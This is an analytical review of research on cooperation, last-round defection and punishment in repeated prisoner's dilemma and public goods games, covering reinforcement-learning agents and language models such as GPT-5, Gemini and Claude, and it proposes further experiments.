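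Each agent played half its training games with another learning agent and half with fixed partners. A fixed partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent's input did not identify which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both. The first was ordinary independent learning. The second trained a model to predict how the game would continue, simulated the next 15 rounds after each possible action, and favoured the action with the better simulated result.

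The agents can't have learned cooperation directly from the fixed partners, because cooperating with most of them doesn't raise an agent's score. An agent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when its partner cooperates. If a partner's reply depended only on the agent's last move, cooperating would raise the agent's score only when it raised the partner's probability of cooperating by more than one half. With randomly chosen probabilities, that happens for one partner in eight. Weis and colleagues proposed a less direct explanation with three steps and tested each step separately.

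An agent that meets many partners without knowing which one it is playing must work that out from the partner's moves. Weis and colleagues trained agents only against the fixed partners, and these agents learned to identify a partner's strategy and settle on the best response within a single game. Their network's parameters stayed the same while they adapted, much as a language model's do when it adapts to its prompt.

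A partner can manipulate an agent that adapts to it, for instance through extortion, which here means making cooperation the other player's best option while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose an extorter never cooperates after the other player defects, and cooperates 70 percent of the time after the other player cooperates. Each time the other player cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points in the next round, so its best response is to always cooperate. It then earns 0.4 points a round, while the extorter earns 1.3. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

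In the final step, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. If both follow the rule in the example, each can gain by cooperating more than 70 percent of the time, because the other's rule still returns 1.4 points for every point spent. Both therefore move towards full cooperation. The actual agents were more complicated, but they also became more cooperative, both during each game and from one training update to the next.

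Two ablations support this account. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners and trained the agents only against each other, the agents ended up in mutual defection. The same happened when each agent was told whom it was facing, even though the mix of partners hadn't changed. The second result is more informative. An agent that knows it has a fixed partner doesn't need to infer anything, and it can learn a separate way of playing against other learners. Training for those games is then much like ordinary independent learning between two agents, which leads to defection.

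Son and colleagues also found that knowing a partner's identity can reduce cooperation, in experiments where agents chose their partners. When an agent saw only a partner's latest move, also showing it the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 percent. They give a different explanation, that defectors could pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that would retaliate. With a history of five or ten moves, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

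The third step of the explanation is the least secure. With ordinary independent learning, the two extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already adapt to what they read and train on varied material. This remains untested. Piche and colleagues' models could also adapt to their prompts, but independent learning still made them greedy. They had trained only against current and older copies of themselves, so the result fits the first ablation and suggests that an agent's own earlier versions are not varied enough as training partners.

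### Could the agents tell which round was last?

These results bear on backward induction only if the agents could recognise the final round.

| Experiment | Length of a game | What the policy could use |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | No last round | Both players' previous moves |
| Duque and colleagues | 16 rounds | All earlier moves |
| Piche and colleagues | 10 rounds | The conversation so far |
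| Weis and colleagues | 100 rounds | All earlier moves and rewards |

Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds as a stand-in for an endless game, and judged this long enough for networks of that size. The agents had no round counter. A network with memory could in principle learn to count to 100, but it would gain little by doing so, since defecting once at the end adds 1 point to a total of about 100. The algorithm that simulates 15 rounds ahead follows the same procedure in round 99 as in round 1, so it may well have been simulating rounds that would never take place. The cooperation in this experiment is therefore better evidence about indefinite games than about finite ones. It resembles Neyman's result that players can cooperate to the end of a finite game if they lack the memory to count its rounds.

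Piche and colleagues' experiment is closer to a real test. Their instructions for the prisoner's dilemma refer to "all rounds" without giving a number, but the model could see every earlier round, and after thousands of ten-round games it could have learned that the tenth was the last. The training rule also made defection in that round easy to learn, because it credited each move only with the rewards from that round onwards, so a move in round ten was credited only with the points from round ten.

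The average scores show that the agents did not simply learn to defect at the end. Two players who cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth average 2.8 points a round, while agents trained with the full method averaged 2.96. Agents trained without older copies averaged 2.84, so they may have defected more in the last round. Piche and colleagues also report that training on games of fixed or random length made no difference when they treated the game as endless and discounted later rewards, but they give no figures.

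At least three explanations are possible. The models may never have learned that round ten was special, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about known horizons. They may have settled on cooperation so firmly that they hardly ever tried defecting in the last round, and so never learned that it earned more. Or the alignment term may have outweighed the gain from defecting. That term still applies in round ten, because a reward in the last round also raises the value of the partner's earlier cooperation. In effect, the agents' shared future is the next training game, so an agent has a reason to reward its partner even when the current game has no rounds left.

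Adding a round counter to the prompt and reporting cooperation for each round would help separate these explanations. If the agents still cooperated in round ten with a counter, the reason could not be that they didn't know when the game ends. It would also be useful to run the same test on a partner trained by independent learning against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The best response to tit-for-tat in this ten-round game is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which averages 3.2 points per round, compared with 3 for cooperating in every round.

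### From pairs to groups

Most of this evidence comes from two-player games. Reciprocity is much more fragile in a larger group, where a player can't withhold contributions from one defector without also withholding them from everyone else. For example, three players might always match the average contribution of the others while a fourth always free-rides. If the three start at 20 tokens, each sees an average of 13.3 and gives that in the next round. Their contributions keep falling by a third each round, to 8.9 and then 5.9, even though all three are willing to reciprocate.

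Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give a version of Advantage Alignment for any number of players. It replaces the partner's advantage with the sum of all the other players' advantages. In round ten of the standard game, contributing one more token costs a player 0.6 and gives the other three 1.2 in total, so the update for that token is

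−0.6 + 1.2 × βγ × (discounted sum of the player's earlier advantages)

With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, training favours contributing in the last round whenever that sum is above about 0.56 tokens. The player would learn to contribute after games that had gone better than usual and withhold after worse ones. Since advantages average zero, the sum would often fall below that threshold. The rule also cannot single out a free-rider, because a contribution gives each of the other three players the same 0.4 tokens.

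Duque, Ciuca and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them but costs the company that spends it. The simulation as first published was barely a dilemma, so they made this spending 70 times more effective. The method then produced more total wealth than standard reinforcement learning, even when the standard learners got extra rewards for investing in climate-conscious companies. The gain came from better timing of the spending, not from more of it. The 2024 paper also reports strong results in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven players share a stock that regrows. Both results suggest that the method works with more than two players. But neither game has the simple repeated structure of the public goods game, so they provide little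 evidence about its last round.

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, used a game much closer to the standard one. In their prisoner's dilemma for three to five players, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives every other player 2. This is the same as a public goods game with an endowment of 3 tokens, all-or-nothing contributions and m = 2/3. The shaping agent played 1,000 games of 100 rounds with the same partners, independent learners that updated their policies after every game. Its own policy changed only after all 1,000 games, so its reward included the effects of its play on what the others learned.

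A single shaping agent usually raised the group's total payoff above what independent learners achieved by themselves, but this benefit shrank as groups grew. The shaping agent gained partly by exploiting the others. Adding more shaping agents helped only up to a point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were shaping agents. When shaping agents were the majority, they exploited the remaining independent learners so heavily that total payoffs fell.

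The difficulty depended on more than group size. In another of Souly and colleagues' games, everyone benefited only if at least three players contributed. Players choosing at random reach that number 31 percent of the time in a group of four and 50 percent in a group of five, so the larger group was more likely to reach a good outcome by chance early in training. Two shaping agents could coordinate in three-player games that required a majority to cooperate, but shaping agents failed to coordinate in larger groups.

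Researchers can also change the rewards instead of the learning rule. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), neighbouring agents adjust each other's rewards during training, so that an agent that exploits its neighbours loses reward.

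## Do language models defect in the last round, and does defection spread backwards?

The first three views differ on whether a language model that knows a game lasts ten rounds will defect throughout, defect only near the end, or mostly ignore the end. On the fourth view, models from different developers should behave differently in the same game, because each developer trains its models in its own way.

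The evidence that several models defect in the last round is now fairly clear, but there is almost no evidence that defection spreads back to earlier rounds, as it did among the students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment.

### Games with a hidden end

A test of backward induction only works if the players know when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected an earlier release of their own work, in which language models exchanged messages and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first release compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of defection in every round. They later found that the prompt had given only the current round number and no information about when the game would end.

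Every game in fact lasted 15 rounds, and average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent to the end. Backward induction makes no prediction for a game with no known end, so the corrected version withdraws the comparison.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that a limit on answer length had cut some models off before they gave a move, and that the software had silently filled in a fixed move instead. An error like this can produce the same steady, unresponsive play as a trained habit, and it is most likely to affect reasoning models, which write the most before they answer.

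### "10 rounds" or "at least 10 rounds"

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, compared games with a known and an unknown last round. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt called the two actions L and R, and in every round it listed all the earlier moves and gave the current round number. The two versions of the game differed in one sentence, which said that the interaction lasts either "10 rounds" or "at least 10 rounds". In each version, every model played one game against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 15 games.

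Every model cooperated in every round when the game lasted at least ten rounds. Four of the models did the same when it lasted exactly ten, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. This earned it 32 points against each of the other models, which got 27. Against a copy of itself it earned 28, two fewer than if both had cooperated to the end.

The 15 games give only six last-round answers per model, including two from the game against a copy of itself. Each model gave all six in response to exactly the same prompt, because everyone had cooperated for the first nine rounds. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic, so the repeated answers add little information. The result is clear for this prompt, but a different wording might change it.

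Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models used backward induction. This is fair for four of them, because they didn't take the first step of defecting in the last round, which requires no beliefs about the other player. I don't think the conclusion follows for GPT-5, which defected only in round ten. Against a partner who cooperates until somebody defects, that earns 32 points, while defecting from round nine earns 30 and defecting from the start earns 14. GPT-5 therefore played the best strategy against such a partner, and a model that understood backward induction perfectly could have made the same choice.

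GPT-5 could have earned more points by defecting earlier only in the game against its own copy. If it had predicted that its partner would defect in round ten, it could have defected in round nine and earned 30 points instead of 28. But the prompt described the partner only as "another agent", so GPT-5 had no particular reason to predict this.

### The last round and the single round

If a model defects in the last round because no rounds follow, it should also defect in a one-round game. Pal and colleagues ran that game too, 50 times per model, and told the model in the prompt that there would be no further interaction.

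| Model | Cooperated in the single-round game | Round ten of exactly ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | Cooperated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 50 | Cooperated |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | Cooperated |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | Defected |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | Cooperated |

GPT-5 behaves like a selfish player with a reputation to protect. Llama cooperates whether or not more rounds will follow, which is consistent with either a habit of cooperating or a preference for it. The other three models are harder to explain, because they nearly always defect against a stranger in a single round but cooperate in the last round with a partner who has cooperated nine times.

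A player who values mutual cooperation, like Chakraborty's efficiency-seekers, would do this because nine rounds of cooperation give it good reason to expect its partner to cooperate in the tenth. A model that only continues the pattern of earlier rounds would do the same. One could separate these explanations by playing a single round in which the model is told that its partner has already chosen to cooperate. An efficiency-seeker would still cooperate, but a model that continues patterns would have no earlier rounds to copy.

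The prompt also didn't include an instruction to maximize points, only a statement that each model's final reward was the total it accumulated. In a separate test with an unspecified number of rounds, Pal and colleagues added the instruction "Maximize your own number of points". Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o then defected in the first round in all 50 trials, while GPT-5 and Llama cooperated in all 50. Adding this instruction to the ten-round game would tell us little about how a known last round affects Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, since they defect from the start even without one.

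### Responses to the stopping probability

Pal and colleagues also told the models that the game would stop after each round with a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. They asked for a move in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times each. With these payoffs, as in the standard public goods game, a player whose partner never forgives a defection earns more by defecting than by cooperating once the stopping probability exceeds 0.5. A player who considers the horizon should become warier of cooperating as the probability approaches 0.5.

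Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at all four stopping probabilities, and Llama's answers barely changed. GPT-4o's answers changed, but in no consistent direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 98 percent of first rounds at a stopping probability of 0.01 and in either 20 or 46 percent at 0.5 (two tables in the paper disagree). GPT-5 cooperated in nearly all first rounds and always after mutual cooperation, whatever the stopping probability. But after a round in which it had exploited its partner, it returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 trials at the lowest probability and in only 9 of 50 at the highest.

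So Gemini reacted to the risk that the game might end soon but ignored a certain end in round ten. GPT-5 reacted to the certain end but not to the risk, at least as long as both players had cooperated so far. Evidently, how a model responds to one kind of ending doesn't reliably predict how it responds to the other.

Results can also change between versions of a model. Pal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 defected in every round whenever the prompt gave a stopping probability, however small. GPT-4o kept cooperating in the first round and after mutual cooperation.

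### Round-by-round results for more models

Affonso tested far more models, 25 from seven developers, and always stated the number of rounds in the prompt. The nine most capable were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These nine played only against scripted opponents that, for example, played tit-for-tat, always defected or chose at random. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played each other.

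The table shows the percentage of games in which a model cooperated in a given round. The figures pool several kinds of game, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three four-player public goods games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
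| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 18.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The two recent Gemini models and GPT-4.1 defected in practically every last round, after cooperating much more often in round nine. Both Opus models and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in well over half of last rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that Affonso says is usual for people in a finite prisoner's dilemma. Sonnet 4.5 fell in between, losing about half its remaining cooperation in round ten.

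The samples are small, since each frontier model met each scripted opponent only once in each game. One of Affonso's notes on method gives as few as 7 games for a frontier model, but the percentages are only consistent with the 56 to 90 games listed elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, went from cooperating in 33 of 61 games to none.

Pooling the opponents is a bigger problem, because a model may defect in round ten to punish a partner who defected in round nine. But I don't think retaliation can explain the drop to zero. Some of the scripted opponents always cooperate, and a model that was only retaliating would have kept cooperating with them.

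Retaliation probably explains much of the defection by the Claude models. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. If those rates held in round ten and 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate in 57 percent of games. Affonso doesn't report how many opponents cooperated in each round, but the share over the whole game was 72 percent. A cooperation rate of 57 percent in round ten therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 betrayed 43 percent of its cooperative partners. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Claude models cooperated 100 percent of the time with an opponent that always cooperates, so they must have cooperated in the last round too.

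Retaliation against opponents that occasionally defect is a more likely cause of the slower decline between rounds five and nine than unravelling. If models were defecting early because they foresaw the end, we would expect a larger decline in Gemini 3 Pro, which always defected in round ten, than in Opus 4.6, which showed no additional drop in that round. But the decline was 12 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 24 for Opus 4.6.

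Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour to the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. The written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models is consistent with this, since it often referred to trust and reputation until round nine and then switched to words such as "defect". For the Claude models, Affonso suggests that training has made cooperation valuable to them for its own sake, but accepts that they may just be disinclined to apply backward induction here. A control like the harmony game of de Melo and colleagues would show whether the Gemini models still defect at the end when this earns them less, and whether the Claude models respond to the payoffs at all.

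### Defection from the first round

GPT-5 Nano behaved as standard theory predicts for selfish players, but that is weak evidence that it reasoned its way to defection. All of Affonso's games had a stated length, so we can't tell whether the model defected because the game would end or would have defected anyway. It cooperated only 2 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, so it was hardly responding to its opponents. Defecting from the start also scores poorly against opponents such as tit-for-tat.

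A model can decide to always defect without considering the last round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of Qwen3-8B in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The model reasons that if its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more, so it defects. This is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the current move affects the partner's later moves.

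Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that maximising the payoff in one round may not give the highest total score. The reasoning model kept cooperating with generous partners for much longer, but its cooperation with exploitative ones still collapsed quickly. If backward induction had caused its defection, a reminder to consider the whole game should have made little difference.

The models that Piche and colleagues trained defected in every round of a ten-round game. This defection may not have spread backwards from the last round, since independent learners also defect in games with no last round.

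### Gradual declines in groups

The study closest to the standard public goods game is *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025). Groups of three agents played ten rounds and knew the number of rounds in advance. In each round, each agent contributed either 10 tokens or nothing. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so m was about 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97. At the highest value, a player who contributed lost only a third of a token per round by doing so.

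Between 40 and 60 percent of agents contributed at first, and contributions fell to low levels by the end of the game. Contributions were higher when the multiplier was higher. They fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese rather than English, although the rules were the same.

This decline looks more like the human pattern than the flat contributions that Teo and Bin Tareaf found in smaller models. But Huynh and colleagues gave their agents cooperative or selfish personalities, and the selfish agents contributed at most about 2 percent of the time. Conditional cooperators reacting to these free-riders could therefore produce the decline even without a known end. The study also had no version with an indefinite horizon for comparison. The decline is compatible with unravelling but gives little support for it.

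Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe a gradual decline that does depend on the end of the game. Their agents, based on Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a resource or chose how much to produce for a common market. In both games, everyone earns more if all hold back. Yao and colleagues studied the agents' written reasoning and their moves, and fitted a formula to them in which each agent cares about its own payoff plus some fraction of the others' payoffs. When the agents can see each other's moves and nobody has broken the cooperation, that fraction is

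weight on the others' payoffs in the next round = rounds left / total number of rounds

In a ten-round game, the weight is 0.9 in round two, 0.5 in round six and 0.1 in round ten. Agents in these games can choose any quantity, so they can reduce cooperation gradually, which is impossible when they can only cooperate or defect.

I would treat this formula as a description of the agents' reasoning rather than a test of it, since Yao and colleagues built it to match what the agents had written. One of their prompts also explained why cooperating would benefit the agents and advised them to punish exploitation. But one could check the formula's prediction for a fifty-round game, where the weight would fall to one half in round 26, with 25 rounds still to play. The reputation account instead predicts full cooperation until much nearer the end.

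Hiding the number of rounds did not make these agents cooperate more steadily, although the theory of indefinite games suggests it might. Yao and colleagues report that the agents seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and that this varied a lot between models.

### Do first defections move earlier with experience?

People who play the same finite game many times learn to defect earlier. The main attempt to reproduce this with language models is by Jung and colleagues, who used five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 7B Think. Five copies of a model formed a society. In each episode, every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers recorded the round in which each agent first defected, or 11 if it never did. If defection spread backwards, this number should fall from one episode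 to the next.

No clean pattern of this kind appeared. Many agents switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, or defected early for no apparent reason, whereas experienced people cooperate for a while and then defect until the end. Such an agent's first defection is weak evidence of when it expects cooperation to end. Embrey and colleagues saw something similar in human beginners, whose early defections hid how their thresholds moved.

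The design also made unravelling unlikely. Agents could see all the moves in their current game, but for earlier episodes they saw only anonymous totals of how often players had cooperated and defected. Selten and Stoecker's students could remember that a partner had defected in round nine and plan to defect in round eight next time. The agents couldn't do this because the totals didn't show when the defections happened.

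### Newer models

The most recent models with published round-by-round results in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, which may not behave the same way. In Affonso's data, average cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash.

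The same model can behave very differently in two experiments. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of both ten-round games run by Pal and colleagues. In Affonso's experiment it cooperated only 20 percent of the time, and did so more often after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. The games, opponents, temperature and wording all differed, so it isn't clear which of these caused the change in behavior.

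### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would use the standard public goods game with four copies of one model, and tell all four that everyone has received the same instructions and wants to earn as many tokens as possible. The following versions would separate most of the explanations:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Exactly ten rounds, and a continuation probability of 0.9 | Whether a known end matters when the expected length is the same |
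| A single round | Whether the model contributes when there is no future to protect |
| Exactly fifty rounds | Whether withholding starts at a fixed distance from the end, at a fixed fraction of the game or at a fixed round |
| Exactly ten rounds with m above 1 | Whether the model withholds at the end even when contributing pays |
| Three scripted partners who always contribute | Whether late withholding is more than retaliation |

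Each version needs many runs with varied wording. If a model contributes in the last round of every one of 50 independent runs, its true rate of withholding could still be as high as about 6 percent.

To test whether defection spreads backwards with experience, the same agents should play at least 50 ten-round games in changing groups, with every earlier round recorded in the prompt. Before each game, each agent should also write down the round in which it plans to stop contributing, because its play won't reveal that plan if its partners stop first. If defection spreads backwards, the planned round should move earlier over the games. The experiment would also need a control series with an indefinite horizon, since contributions can also fall because agents keep meeting free-riders.

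A simpler test could also show whether a model can take the second step of backward induction, without depending on what it believes about its partners. The prompt would say that the other three players are programs that contribute all their tokens through round nine, stop early if anyone withholds, and contribute nothing in round ten. A player who wants tokens should then withhold in round nine, gaining 12 tokens and losing nothing, because the others will contribute nothing in round ten anyway. Experimenters could then have the programs stop contributing in round nine, then in round eight, and so on.

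If GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro always stopped contributing one round before the programs did, that would show that the model can reason backwards and that it cooperates until round nine in ordinary games because it expects its partners to cooperate too. If it kept contributing until round ten, its last-round defection would be almost entirely a response to the words "round 10 of 10".

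## Does the threat of punishment keep contributions up?

In most of the games so far, a player could respond to a free-rider only by withholding their own contributions. A punishment stage lets players target the free-rider directly. People contribute far more when they can punish, even in a round they know is the last. Reinforcement learners can also learn to punish usefully, though mostly when researchers give them an extra incentive to do so. The small language models that have played the standard game contributed about the same amount or less when punishment was available.

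### How much punishment is enough

In the standard game, a player who keeps 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 12. Each token spent on punishment removes 3, so the others must together spend more than 4 tokens to make free-riding unprofitable. They can only spend whole tokens, so they need 5. The free-rider then ends the round with 44 − 15 = 29 tokens, less than the 32 from contributing. A player who withholds only part of the endowment gains 0.6 tokens for each token withheld, so the others must spend a little over 0.2 per token withheld to make that unprofitable.

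Punishment can deter free-riding without being certain. Suppose each of the other three players has a 0.3 probability of spending 5 tokens to take 15 from a free-rider. The expected loss is 3 × 0.3 × 15 = 13.5 tokens, which exceeds the 12 gained by free-riding, so a selfish player does better on average by contributing, in round ten as well as round one. But deterrence depends on how much more free-riders lose than contributors. If the group also takes 6 tokens from each contributor, it has to take more than 18 from a free-rider.

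### Who pays for it

Punishment creates a second dilemma, because each member would rather leave it to someone else. If a free-rider loses 15 tokens to punishment and contributes fully from then on, each of the other three members gains 8 tokens a round, but only the punisher pays the 5 tokens it costs to punish.

If one punisher is enough and r later rounds benefit, each of the three is indifferent between punishing and waiting when

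5 = 8r × (chance that neither of the other two punishes)

With one later round, each punishes with probability 0.21 and the free-rider escapes 49 percent of the time. With five later rounds, each punishes with probability 0.65 and the free-rider escapes only 4 percent of the time. (Selfish players who all know when the game ends lose even this reason to punish, since nobody will contribute later anyway.)

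When one player punishes another, the group loses more than the punisher does. Spending 5 tokens to remove 15 destroys 20 tokens, while one more full contributor adds 12 a round to the group's total. The group gains overall only if the free-rider then contributes fully for at least two rounds, so punishment should benefit the group more often in long games than in short ones.

### People punish even when they can't gain from it

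Fehr and Gächter had each participant play ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without. In groups that changed every round, the punishment stage roughly tripled average contributions, even though punishers were unlikely to benefit if the players they punished contributed more later. The less a player contributed relative to the rest of the group, the more the others punished that player. In groups that stayed together, most participants still contributed everything in the last round with punishment.

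*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested whether people punish to influence others. The experimenters delayed the news of who had lost tokens, so punishing someone could not change how that person played in the meantime. If people punished to teach free-riders a lesson, they should have punished less. The paper instead reports a small increase in both punishment and payoffs.

Higher contributions don't always mean higher earnings. According to Engelmann and Nikiforakis, groups often earn less when members can punish each other, but the gap tends to close over the course of a game because cooperation rises and people need to punish less. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) therefore compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in fixed groups, and found that punishment raised both cooperation and earnings over 50 rounds. Gächter explained that "punishment just works as a threat", which players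 rarely have to carry out (Bryner, *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*).

The long game still had an end effect. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes a sharp drop in average earnings in round 50, when some players risked free-riding and others punished them without fear of retaliation. The threat of punishment had kept players cooperating for 49 rounds, but carrying it out reduced earnings.

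Punishment also fails when people punish the wrong members. Herrmann and colleagues found that in some cities participants often punished members who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Revenge is one likely motive, since free-riders who have lost tokens can punish the contributors they suspect of punishing them. Where this "antisocial" punishment was common, the punishment stage raised contributions little or not at all. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston.

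*Winners don't punish* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which Anna Dreber, Martin Nowak and colleagues added costly punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players who earned most tended not to punish. Training agents on their own earnings may therefore remove their willingness to punish before the group can benefit from it.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly studied punishment in two environments that resemble video games. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes the versions that Edward Hughes and colleagues used in 2018. The agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, see only the area near them, and earn 1 point for each apple they collect.

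Harvest is a common-pool game. An apple grows back faster when other apples are within three squares of it, and never grows back if there are none. An agent that strips a patch earns more now but leaves fewer apples for everyone later. Cleanup is closer to a public goods game. Apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard, so each agent earns more by picking apples while others clean.

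In both, an agent can give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from the agent it hits. This punishment is far stronger than in the standard game, where each token spent removes 3. One hit from the beam cancels the gain from 50 apples, so even a small risk of being hit should deter over-harvesting.

Independent learners have trouble discovering that the threat of punishment can keep contributions up. Early in training, agents shoot more or less at random, so an agent gets hit about as often whether it cleans the river or not, and it learns nothing about cleaning from being hit. Agents also lose a point immediately each time they shoot, so they learn to shoot less before shooting can deter anyone.

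Hughes and colleagues got round this by changing what the agents value. They borrowed a model of inequity aversion from economics, in which a player dislikes being behind others and, separately, dislikes being ahead:

utility = own reward − α × (total amount by which others are ahead)/(n − 1) − β × (total amount by which others are behind)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of players, α measures something like envy, and β measures something like guilt. Hughes and colleagues compared running averages of rewards rather than single-step rewards because agents collect apples at different moments.

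Guilt helped most in Cleanup. An agent that picks apples while others clean gets ahead of them and immediately loses utility, so it can learn not to free-ride before the river fills with waste. Envy helped in Harvest because envious agents fined those who took more than they did, which made over-harvesting unprofitable.

The same approach would work less well in the standard public goods game. If one contributor spends 1 token to punish a free-rider, the gap between them narrows by 2 tokens, but the punisher also falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. The total amount by which others are ahead of the punisher stays the same, so no amount of envy makes it worthwhile to punish alone. If the other two contributors are also spending 1 token each, joining them is worthwhile whenever α + β is above 1.5. In Harvest, a single hit can close a gap of up to 49 points, so one envious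 agent has enough reason to punish alone.

Wei and colleagues later combined concern for others' rewards with a preference for equal rewards, and applied both to the rewards an agent expects rather than those it has already received. In both games, their agents earned more as a group and shared it more equally than standard or inequity-averse learners. The researchers attribute the contributions to the concern for others and the mutual behaviour to the preference for equality. The agents therefore cooperated because of what they valued, so the result is not evidence that the threat of punishment alone can keep contributions up.

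### Learning what the group punishes

Inequity aversion requires every agent to know what the others earn, which is often unrealistic. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) assumed that agents could see every act of punishment in the group, but not each other's rewards or policies. Each agent used these punishments to train a classifier, a small network that labels behaviour as approved or disapproved. The agent then got an extra reward for punishing behaviour its classifier labelled disapproved, and a penalty for punishing behaviour it labelled approved.

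This produces a bandwagon effect. Once a few agents happen to punish one behaviour slightly more than others, the classifiers detect the difference, more agents join in, and the behaviour no longer benefits the agents who do it. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, shared norms emerged and, under some conditions, helped the group overcome free-riding. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee a useful norm. A group that starts by punishing the agents who clean the river could entrench that norm just as firmly.

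Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) studied agents that gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous but made them ill only much later. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo, an agent that ate it became visibly marked and others could punish it. Agents learned to avoid the berry faster with the taboo than without it, because an immediate penalty is much easier to learn from than a delayed illness.

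Köster and colleagues then also made a harmless berry taboo. Adding this pointless rule raised average returns. The agents had more rule-breakers to practise punishing, so they learned to punish earlier. Agents learned to obey the rules only after others had learned to enforce them, so the useful rule took hold sooner.

Both studies avoided the dilemma of who does the punishing by rewarding agents for it. Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded punishment that matched the group's, and Köster and colleagues rewarded punishment of marked offenders. The results show that learners can acquire norms quickly once enforcement is rewarded, but they leave open whether selfish learners would ever start enforcing. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) defines a norm as a rule for how a player should act, paired with an expectation of how others will act. A selfish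 learner can pick up the expectation by watching who gets punished, but it still needs some reason to punish anyone itself.

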